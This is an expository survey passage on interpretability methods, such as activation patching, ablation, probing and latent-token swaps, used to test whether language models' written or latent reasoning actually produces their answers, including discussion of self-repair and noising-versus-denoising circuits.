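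As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced the activations with random vectors of the same length. The model still gave the correct answer in 20.7% of cases, so the content of the activation matters for most of the successes. But the researchers did not measure how many problems would have at least one success if every patch were random, so the 99.5% figure lacks a comparable baseline.

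Accuracy also does not show how a patch succeeded. After some patches, the model ignored the instruction to give only the answer and wrote out new reasoning. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full chain of reasoning, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a short final answer. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), and patches from verbs worked more often than those from the results of calculations (41.8% against 19.2%). If the patches had mainly transferred a finished answer, those from late tokens and results should have worked best. Many of the patches probably just prompted the model to reason.

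The study also reports a probability-based patch effect, (p − q) / q, where p is the probability that the direct-answer run gives to its own answer before the patch and q is the probability of the same answer afterward. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives 17, and a fall to 0.01 gives 89. The effect was high for every kind of token, including those whose patches rarely led to the correct answer. This is a clean-answer measure, with the direct run as the clean run, so it shows that the patch displaced the original answer but not which answer replaced it. The probability of the gold answer immediately after the patch, before the model writes anything, would be a better test of whether the activation already contained the solution.

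In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) had models reason in writing through problems of the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They patched activations from a run on one problem into a run on another, covering one equation and four layers at a time, and kept the rest of the written text fixed. A patch succeeded if the model then gave the first problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the later part of the reasoning often succeeded, while patching the problem statement had little effect.

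Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. This result is partly due to the fixed text, because once the chain contains "B = 5, A = 1 + 5", the model can get the answer from those numbers without the problem statement. The experiment shows that the model uses the written steps once they exist, but not how it came to write them, which Kudo and colleagues say is outside their scope. The problem statement could also have an influence too weak to change the top answer, which their success rate would not measure.

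### Answers formed before the reasoning

A model might already have its answer before it writes the first step of its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for this in five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible or whether a historical statement contained an anachronism. A probe on the last token before the reasoning predicted the model's eventual answer with a ranking score above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. Cox and colleagues trained the probe on the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct. Training it on correctness would not have tested whether the model already had an answer.

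Cox and colleagues then altered the reasoning on 50 correctly answered questions for each combination of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer usually changed more. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the ellipsis changed 6% of answers and the opposing reasoning changed 78%. They suggest that the models form an answer in advance but abandon it when the text contradicts it. The ellipsis test is limited evidence for this, because it shows that a model can answer without its reasoning but not that it did so in the original run.

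The details of the prompt also matter. On logic puzzles, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% with reasoning and 72.4% when the prompt and its examples contained only answers. At least 13% of its correct answers should therefore have depended on the reasoning, but the ellipsis changed none of the 50 correct answers tested. The ellipsis version kept the worked examples with their reasoning, which may have helped the model.

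The flip rates also don't measure how probable each answer was. Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so a less probable answer would flip more often. With two options, a flip rate of 20% could mean that every clean answer fell to a probability of about 0.73 before temperature scaling, or that one in five fell to zero and the others did not change. Recording the clean answer's probability for each question would distinguish these cases.

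To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's vector to the model's activations at every token after the prompt. This changed more answers than random vectors of the same length did, though strong random vectors also changed about half, as expected if the model was guessing. They acknowledge that their vector also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have favored "yes" or "no" directly. In some runs, the reasoning stayed true and the answer contradicted it, which fits either explanation. A cleaner test would stop adding the vector before the answer begins and then measure the clean-answer probability, so any change would have to come from the reasoning.

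The same methods worked much less well on GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, adding its vector changed few answers. The model may therefore make little use of the early signal that the probe finds.

Kudo and colleagues found few early answers even in ordinary chat models. On two-step arithmetic problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the final digit with at most 17.9% accuracy before the reasoning began and 97.4% during it. The difference in tasks probably explains most of the contrast with the results of Cox and colleagues, whose probes also did worst on puzzles that needed several steps. A model may need only recall to classify a sentence about sports as plausible, but it usually has to calculate a sum. Some of that calculation may still happen early, because the probe's accuracy for the intermediate value B, which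 takes one addition, reached 50.5% before the reasoning, well above chance for a single digit. Kudo and colleagues did not count this as an early answer because they required 90% accuracy.

### Models trained on swapped reasoning

Correct answers can also follow reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on synthetic math problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. For one model, they paired every training problem with the reasoning for a different one. The model learned to write irrelevant reasoning, none of which passed the check, but it still correctly answered 82% of problems in the difficulty range it had trained on.

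| Reasoning in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 (harder than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Start of the reasoning scrambled (30% of sentences) | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The swapped model's 82% is less surprising given that the model trained without any reasoning scored higher. Short problems dominate the average, and both models could solve most of them directly. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped model scored 19.9%, while always answering zero would score about 15%. The high overall average shows, as a question-only control would, that many of the problems did not require written reasoning.

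The model with scrambled reasoning is a stronger case of text that helps without being valid. Its chains began with an unreadable block of tokens, so none passed the check either, but it scored 50 percentage points higher than the model without reasoning on problems with 15 operations. Even the model trained only on correct reasoning used invalid reasoning in 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23.

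Puduppully and colleagues note that they did not measure whether the text caused the answers. They changed the models' training data, so their results cannot show whether a particular answer depended on the chain of reasoning before it. An experimenter could test this by taking the model trained on correct reasoning, replacing one of its finished chains with a chain from another problem, and measuring the probability of its original answer. On a short problem, accuracy might not change, but a clear fall in that probability would still show that the model had been using the text.

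## Testing whether latent reasoning tokens affect the answer

Latent reasoning tokens are vectors with no text, so researchers can't change a number in them as they could in a written chain of thought. They instead delete the tokens, overwrite them or swap them between problems, and see whether this affects the answer.

### How Coconut and CODI reason without words

An ordinary language model selects a token at each step and uses it as the next input. A latent reasoning model uses its final-layer vector as the next input instead of selecting a token.

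Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two models of this kind, Coconut and CODI. Both models produce six latent tokens between special start and end markers, then write the answer in the usual way. CODI also passes each vector through a small two-layer network before reusing it.

Their training also differs. Coconut's training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with latent tokens until no text is left. CODI learns written and latent reasoning at the same time, and its training pulls the model's internal state at a key token in the latent version toward its state in the written version.

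The experimenter can delete latent tokens by inserting the closing marker early, which removes both the vectors and the computation the model would have done at those positions. Overwriting the vectors with zeros, noise or an average removes only their content, because the model can still use the extra positions to process the question. Swapping in vectors from another problem also keeps the positions, with the advantage that the model actually produces such vectors. Each latent token depends on the ones before it, so the experimenter must decide whether to let the model recompute the later tokens or hold them fixed.

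### Stopping the reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small, older models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. They used one set of arithmetic word problems, GSM8k-Aug, and two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. The puzzles consist of statements such as "Every wumpus is a zhorpus", and the model has to work out which category something belongs to.

The researchers forced each model to answer after zero to five latent tokens and compared the result with its answer after all six, which served as the clean answer. They recorded the number of tokens at which the two answers first matched, and the number after which the answer no longer changed. If a model answers 12, 30, 70, 30, 70, 70 and 70 after zero to six tokens, its answer first matches at two tokens and is stable from four, which is 67% of its reasoning. For comparison, they ran the same test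 on models that reason in writing, cutting the reasoning short one step at a time.

| Base model | Problems | Written reasoning needed for a stable answer | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
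| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models nearly always gave their final answer before producing any latent tokens. Each puzzle has only two possible answers, so a guess would match the final answer half the time, which is not often enough to produce averages this close to zero.

Overwriting the tokens gave a similar result. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent token with its average over many problems, accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, it fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points. Both Llama models dropped to about 30%, the same as a Llama model trained to answer without reasoning. Both GPT-2 models dropped to 11% or less, below the 16.8% scored by a GPT-2 model trained to answer without reasoning. The averaged tokens may therefore have pushed GPT-2 toward wrong answers as well as removing information.

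### Whether unchanged answers hide a change in probability

Like every test that counts answers, early stopping can miss changes in an answer's probability. The latent tokens might raise the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.99, and the test would show no effect because that answer was already the most probable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this objection, and to address it they measured the probability and rank of the full run's answer after each number of latent tokens.

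On both sets of logic puzzles, the average probability and rank stayed near 1 regardless of how many tokens the model had produced. On arithmetic, both moved toward 1 as the model produced more tokens. Measures of the whole output distribution, such as the overlap between the ten most probable tokens, showed the same contrast.

For the logic puzzles, the answer's rank adds little because an unchanged answer is already ranked first. Its probability is much more informative, because an average close to 1 means that few items can have a low probability. If the average is 0.98, for example, at most 4% of items can have a probability of one half or less. The latent tokens therefore cannot be making many uncertain answers certain. The arithmetic results serve as a control because they show that the same measurement detects an effect where there is one.

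A smaller gap remains because probability saturates near 1 and would barely change if latent tokens further increased an answer's lead in logits. Such tokens would make no practical difference to these answers, but they might make the answers more robust to a disturbance elsewhere in the model. Measuring the logit difference after each number of latent tokens would show whether the lead increases.

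Both tests show only that the model doesn't need the latent tokens to answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the model may still carry out some kind of search in those tokens when it runs uninterrupted, or while it reads the prompt. But an earlier claim that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching many paths in parallel in its latent tokens loses much of its support if the model has the answer before the first latent token.

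### Affecting an answer without improving it

Latent models do better on ProsQA than models trained to answer directly, which seems to contradict these results. However, Coconut and CODI are also trained on the written solutions. To separate the effect of that training from the effect of latent reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained additional models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, depending on a marker in the prompt.

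On the logic puzzles, accuracy with latent reasoning was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with no reasoning, so the advantage probably came from the training. On arithmetic, only one of the four models clearly benefited from latent reasoning. This was the CODI version of GPT-2, which scored 33.7% with latent tokens and 27.8% without. The gain was small or absent in the other three. The Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 22.1% with latent tokens and 22.4% without. For CODI on Llama, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4 points, while an earlier experiment with the same design had found a gain of 4.9.

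These figures do not contradict the large drops on arithmetic in the original models. A model trained only to answer after latent reasoning can come to depend on the latent tokens, even if different training would have taught it to answer as well without them. Deleting the tokens measures that dependence, while comparing the modes of a single model measures how much the tokens help.

### Swapping intermediate values in CODI

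The arithmetic answers depend on latent tokens. To see what those tokens contain, Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each one into vocabulary scores and looked for the numbers in a correct solution. When they also allowed numbers from the question, they found a complete solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems. Solutions taken from other problems turned up only 2–8% of the time, even with five attempts per problem. They stress that this evidence is only correlational.

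Earlier patching experiments on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B provide causal evidence. They used three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people, so the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. The third latent vector usually held the first intermediate value (8 in this example), and the fifth usually held the second (16).

The researchers overwrote one vector at a time with an average taken from other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate value, accuracy did not change. When they had a different value, accuracy fell notably, but only if the researchers overwrote the third or fifth vector. The swap with matching values serves as a control because it also brings in a vector from outside the problem. Since that swap did not lower accuracy, the loss in the other condition must come from the changed value and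 not from overwriting itself.

In a further test, the researchers predicted the new answer that patching should produce. Suppose the experimenter replaces the fifth vector, which holds 16, with an average vector from problems where the second intermediate value is 20. If the model uses this value in its last step, it should now compute 8 + 20 and answer 28. The model almost never gave the predicted answer without patching. It did so much more often with this patch than with no patch or a random vector.

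Correctly predicting the model's changed answer is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy because a model can get a problem wrong in many ways. Damage to the model, confusion about the question or a missing value could each change the answer from 24 to some other number, but would rarely change it to the predicted 28. The prediction follows from a specific claim about what the vector holds and what the model does with it, so a success supports both parts of the claim.

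The predicted answer still appeared in only a minority of cases. The prompt was unchanged and still implied 24, and the model can work out part of the solution directly from the prompt. The probabilities of 24 and 28 after each patch would show whether the vector also influenced the model when it kept its original answer.

The researchers also ran the test in the denoising direction. They averaged the prompt's activations over many versions with different numbers, which lowered accuracy from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the original latent vectors raised it to about 20%. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values did not help. The intermediate values alone are therefore enough to produce some of the correct answers, but not most.

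### Replacing latent tokens in visual models

Some vision-language models also use latent tokens, which they produce after processing an image and a question. Training usually pushes these tokens toward an encoding of the relevant part of the image, so that the model can use that visual information again before it answers.

Several studies found that latent reasoning tokens have little effect on accuracy. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four latent visual reasoning models on two visual perception benchmarks. They replaced the tokens with zeros, noise or an encoding of part of an unrelated picture, or skipped them. For every model and benchmark, at least one of these replacements changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues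 (2026) replaced every latent token in one of the same models, Monet, with a single fixed vector. Accuracy on three benchmarks changed by +0.5, −1.0 and −0.7 points.

Choosing the mildest of four replacements favors a finding of no effect. However, if a model is just as accurate with tokens that contain nothing about the picture, it cannot need their content for that accuracy. Harsher replacements can make the tokens look essential by damaging the model. On questions similar to its training data, an early version of Monet scored 76% normally, 41% with zeros in place of the tokens, and 78% when Viveiros and colleagues skipped the tokens. Since skipping the tokens did not lower accuracy, the zeros must have damaged the model. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a model called Mirage, which began to repeat itself when they set its tokens close to zero.

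In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how much the conclusion can depend on the replacement. They tested two systems that learn to reason from images of written solutions. RoT uses continuous vectors, and DLR-SFT chooses each latent token from a fixed set.

| Latent tokens | Accuracy of RoT | Accuracy of DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 0.42 | About 0.53 |
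| Replaced with a constant | 0.43 | About 0.53 |
| Replaced with random vectors | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Deleted | 0.01 | 0.51 |

RoT is just as accurate when its tokens are swapped for tokens from a different problem, so the tokens don't hold the reasoning. RoT seems to need only something of the right general form in those positions before it can answer. An experimenter who only deleted the tokens would wrongly conclude that they hold the reasoning.

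DLR-SFT's latent tokens seem to have no effect on its answers, although accuracy alone cannot establish this. Wei and colleagues define reliance as any change in the probability distribution over answers when the latent tokens are missing. Those probabilities could change considerably while accuracy stays between 0.51 and 0.53. They also found little attention from the answer to the latent tokens, which makes a large change in the probabilities less likely.

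### Why ReaLVR looks different

Xiao and colleagues report a clearer effect. They trained a visual model, ReaLVR, with an added objective that rewards latent tokens for matching the relevant part of the picture more closely than they match parts of other pictures. Replacing all eight of the model's latent tokens lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59.

The choice of measure may explain part of the contrast with the other studies, because the average probability can drop by 0.11 without changing any answers. When Xiao and colleagues had ReaLVR answer without latent tokens, its accuracy fell by an average of only 3.0 points across four benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the questions and the intervention were different, but a study that measured only accuracy would have placed ReaLVR much closer to the other models.

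The measure cannot be the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues also applied it to LVR, one of the four models that Viveiros and colleagues tested, and the probability LVR assigned to the correct answer fell by only 0.04.

The models differ even more in a test that counts answers. Xiao and colleagues took pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as the color of a mug, so that the same question had a different correct answer for each. They gave the model one picture but replaced all its latent tokens with those from the other. This made the other picture's answer 46.8 percentage points more frequent in ReaLVR, but only 5.8 points more frequent in a version of LVR with further training. Tokens from an unrelated picture had almost no effect in either model. As with the value swaps in CODI, the experimenters knew in advance which new answer to look for, so general damage cannot explain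 ReaLVR's result.

ReaLVR often follows swapped latent tokens but loses little accuracy without any, probably because it can read the answer from either the picture or the tokens. Without the tokens, the picture is usually enough. When the tokens contradict the picture, the model often follows the tokens. Deletion therefore understates how much the tokens can influence the answer.

LVR's small response could mean that its answers don't depend on the tokens, or that the tokens differ so little between the two pictures that swapping them changes almost nothing. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Changing the picture moved LVR's average latent vector by a cosine distance of less than 0.0005, compared with 0.13 to 0.34 for ReaLVR. Li and colleagues also found that the latent tokens of Monet, LVR and Mirage were very similar from one question to the next.

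The training task also affects whether a model uses its latent tokens. Viveiros and colleagues suggest that models learn to ignore these tokens because they usually encode a part of the picture that the model can already see. To test this, they trained a model on pictures with the relevant part masked, so that only the latent tokens contained it. The model scored 75% when given tokens computed from the missing part and 59% when given noise or zeros instead. A model trained the same way on complete pictures scored 79–80% whichever of these tokens it received.

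A model can learn to use good latent tokens without learning to produce them. In another of their experiments, a model had to work out how a Tetris-like shape would look after a rotation. It scored 86% when the experimenters supplied latent tokens computed from a picture of the rotation, but 33% with the tokens it produced itself (chance was 25%). Deleting the tokens such a model produces could therefore have little effect.

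### How the effect changes during training

These results all come from finished models, but Jin and colleagues followed Coconut versions of GPT-2 through training. They trained separate models on ProsQA, on math problems with two answer options, and on the same math problems with free answers. At a series of checkpoints, they replaced all the latent tokens with noise of the same length and measured the flip rate.

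| Task | Flip rate at the first checkpoint tested | Flip rate at the last |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, two options | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Math problems, two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Math problems, free answers | 64.1% | 87.4% |

The share of answers that change is hard to compare across formats. If noise reduced a model to guessing, about half its answers would change when it chose between two options, and nearly all would change when it answered freely. Relative to those limits, the two math models started out almost equally sensitive. The opposite trends are more informative, because guessing does not explain why one model came to depend less on its latent tokens and the other more.

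Part of the increase in sensitivity for free answers may come from the training schedule. The first checkpoint had two latent tokens and the last had six, so the intervention replaced more of the reasoning at the last checkpoint. The two-option model followed the same schedule and still became less sensitive. On ProsQA, Jin and colleagues also replaced only the first one or two tokens at three later checkpoints, and the flip rate again fell to zero.

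Jin and colleagues edited one statement in each ProsQA puzzle so that the other option became correct. Among puzzles that the model had originally answered correctly, the share on which it switched to the new answer fell from 69.5% to 28.3% over ten epochs in the middle of training, even though accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. When they swapped latent tokens between the original and edited puzzles, only 2 of 2,430 answers changed, whether they swapped the first two tokens or all of them. This result does not show what the tokens contained, because the model could still work out the answer from the puzzle it was given.

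The effect also depended on what replaced the latent tokens. In a fully trained CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B, replacing them with zeros changed 36.9% of answers on ProsQA, while noise changed 1.4% and averages changed 0.4%. Testing only with zeros would have suggested that the model relied heavily on its latent tokens.

Jin and colleagues also measured how much the noise reduced the log-probability lead of the model's answer over the other option. They used 68 puzzles on which the model followed the edit at epoch 15 but not from epoch 16 onward. On the original versions of these puzzles, the median reduction rose from 1.87 to 2.38 between those two epochs, while the flip rate across all test questions changed little, from 6.5% to 6.2%. By epoch 48, the noise changed no answers on the test questions, but it still reduced the lead on these 68 puzzles by a median of 0.20. The latent tokens therefore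 still had a slight effect on the model's preference.

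## Deciding what a pattern of results shows about an answer's source

An experimenter can learn more from clean-answer probability, generated-answer confidence and correctness together than separately, but most combinations still have more than one explanation. The first four rows of the table below show results of ablating or noising a component. The fifth shows a result of denoising, and the last applies to any supposed source, such as a written chain of thought.

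| Result | Claim it supports | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean answer becomes less probable but stays first | The component supports the answer, which also has other support | The component only regulates confidence | Check whether all logit leads shrink in the same proportion |
| Another answer takes over with high confidence | The component carries information that selects the answer | The inserted value overrode information from elsewhere | Insert an uninformative constant instead |
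| The clean answer becomes improbable and the model is unsure of everything | The model needed the component's information | The inserted value damaged the model | Use a milder replacement, and test unrelated prompts |
| Nothing changes | The model does not use the component on these items | A backup made up for the loss, or the intervention never took effect | Denoise the component, ablate it together with likely backups, and check that its activation changed |
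| Restoration makes the clean answer more probable but not first | The component carries part of the information | The patch only weakened the leading rival | Check which of the two logits moved, then restore other components too |
| Accuracy holds although the supposed source is gone | The model can answer without that source | The model turned to another source only after the removal, or new errors and corrections cancel out | Remove the alternatives too, and count flips in both directions |

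In the eight-token example, the clean answer had nearly the same probability in the flattened and switched runs, so its probability alone could not have shown which row applied.

A confident new answer is easy to overinterpret because the inserted value may have supplied it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, while spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. Zeros, averages and resampled values all delete all of that information, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing.

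Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage is spoofing by applying optimal ablation to every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. This method replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, that constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as resampled values and 33.0% as much as averages, so at least two thirds of the damage from those three methods was spoofing. However, optimal ablation can understate a component's importance, because the constant can replace anything the component contributes equally on every prompt, such as a general boost to names.

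### Two components in an AND or OR circuit

Noising and denoising can give different results when two components, A and B, supply the same answer. An AND circuit needs clean activations in both components to produce that answer, while an OR circuit needs them in only one. In the table, a run scores 1 if the model answers "Paris" and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | Both clean | One clean | Neither clean | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
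|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit, so neither property implies the other.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they tend to leave out backup routes. They therefore run a denoising search as well, and classify connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as additive. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several routes with the same function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions. The two searches need comparable cutoffs, because a stricter cutoff in one makes additive connections look like AND or OR.

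A component can be sufficient to restore an answer without being the source of the information behind it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising only the neuron restores "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output. Denoising only the head does not, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Noising either one breaks the answer. An experiment that used only denoising would therefore identify the neuron but miss the head that supplied half of its input.

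If an experimenter divides all the activations at one layer into two groups, one group is necessary exactly when the other is not sufficient. This is because corrupting the first group in the clean run produces the same state as restoring the second in the corrupted run.

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, looked for redundancy in seven models. They chose questions that a model answered correctly with a clear photograph and wrongly with a blurred, noisy or dark version. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the activations from the clear version at either the image tokens or the text tokens after them. At the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens repaired 92–100% of the answers, and restoring the text tokens repaired 1–3%. At the last layer tested, the figures were 0–2% for the image tokens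 and 99–100% for the text tokens.

In between was a band of layers, 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.4 in Gemma 4 12B, where either restoration repaired roughly half of the answers or more. Inside this band, the two groups of tokens work like an OR circuit on some questions. An experimenter who corrupted only the image tokens there would find most answers unchanged and might conclude that the model did not use those tokens.

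Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define a number for the disagreement between the two methods:

interaction = effect of noising − effect of denoising.

In the table above, the interaction is 1 for the AND circuit, −1 for the OR circuit, and 0 when contributions add up. Noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically on a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word (rank correlation 0.996). On the indirect-object task with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. GPT-2 small's backup heads scored low under noising because their interaction was negative.

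The choice of measure can also create an interaction. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 3 logits in the corrupted run, two heads each add 2 to the logit of "Paris", and no other token has a noticeable probability.

| Score | Neither head clean | One clean | Both clean | Effect of noising one | Effect of denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
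| Correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The heads' effects add when measured by logit difference, but the heads form an AND circuit when measured by correctness. If "Rome" started only 1 logit ahead, either head could produce "Paris" on its own, so the same heads would form an OR circuit by correctness. An experimenter who counts only correct answers therefore cannot tell whether two components depend on each other or merely add to the same total.

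### How later components make up for a loss

Ablation is especially hard to interpret when later components compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. They first described it in 2022, after they ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small and backup heads took over.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a long-outdated Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they calculated how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the clean answer. They then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell. If nothing compensated, the drop should have been at least as large as the direct contribution, but it was usually smaller. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer,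 also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose the clean answer leads by 2 logits and one layer contributes 3 logits to that lead, while other components work against it. Without compensation, ablating the layer would leave the answer 1 logit behind. If later components make up for 70% of the loss, the lead falls by only 0.9, to 1.1. Accuracy doesn't change, and even the drop in the logit difference is less than a third of the layer's contribution.

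Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the measurement with single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If ablating a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of older models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the logit rose after the ablation. Because of this variation, no fixed percentage can correct an ablation result for self-repair.

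Possibly 30% of the effect came from the final normalization. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so normalization makes the remaining logits larger, which is the reverse of what entropy neurons do. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the logits then grow by 2%, the result is 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. This kind of repair rescales all the logits without changing their order, so it cannot restore an answer that a rival has already overtaken.

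*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures what the backups themselves do. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this increase mattered, the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their clean outputs, which blocks the compensation and leaves the backups' normal contribution in place. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57. The backups also kept about 80% of their increased effect when the researchers held the normalization fixed.

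Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything takes over. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in measured steps instead of deleting it. A dose of 1 is the neuron's clean value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is the midpoint.

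By this measure, the usual ablations apply doses that the experimenter has not chosen. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Replacing the value with the average, 2, is a dose of 0 for both statements. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which goes beyond a full swap. For the false statement it is a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

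Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right verdict at each dose. In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. In 52 of these, it grew as the signal weakened. Some of these parts had opposed the right verdict in the clean run, including one in Gemma 2 whose contribution went from −2.1 to 3.9. The researchers conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present before the signal was weakened. They attribute at most 4.5% of self-repair to normalization, but swapping a neuron's value may not shorten the final vector as removing a head's output does.

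The results for GPT-2's backup heads partly fit this account. Those heads already contributed 0.57 in the clean run and contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers. But Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The straight line also held only within the range of values the neurons normally take, so it doesn't rule out backups that switch on after a larger loss.

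Unchanged accuracy after a component is removed is weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use it. It shows that the rest of the model can produce the answers without that component, but the rest may be behaving differently than it did in the clean run.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Researchers often confuse three claims about an answer's source. The first is that some part of the model contains the information. The second is that the model uses the information from that part in the run being studied. The third, and strongest, is that the model does so in ordinary operation.

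A probe can support only the claim that the information is present. In five of the models Bhutani and colleagues studied, a probe could still read answers from the image tokens at layers where restoring those tokens no longer repaired the model's own answer. By those layers, the text tokens probably already contained the information the model needed.

When an intervention at one place in the model changes the output, it shows that the model used something from that place in that run, but not necessarily what it used. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a research agent that states its confidence after its last search and again after its answer. In runs with wrong answers, they replaced the activation at the earlier confidence statement with the average from runs with right answers. This raised the later confidence by up to 0.36 on a single-digit scale, compared with 0.07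 for the same patch at the last token of the answer. The later statement therefore depends on the earlier one, but the model may simply be repeating the earlier number, which was probably higher in the runs with right answers. The patch also cannot show where the answer came from, because the model had already written the answer.

The claim that a model ordinarily uses a source needs the most evidence, because an intervention can bring in a source the model otherwise ignores. Salazar and colleagues found a route through the text tokens that mattered for naming shapes only when the image was noise, and changing a number in a written sum seemed to shift a model's attention to other numbers. Denoising is especially open to this objection because it starts from a corrupted run. Noising a clean run with values from ordinary inputs is closer to normal use, and an interaction near zero suggests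 that the component's effect doesn't depend much on the state of the rest of the model. The claim is also stronger if the model switches to an answer the experimenter predicted, as in the value swaps with latent tokens, and if the effect holds across varied prompts.

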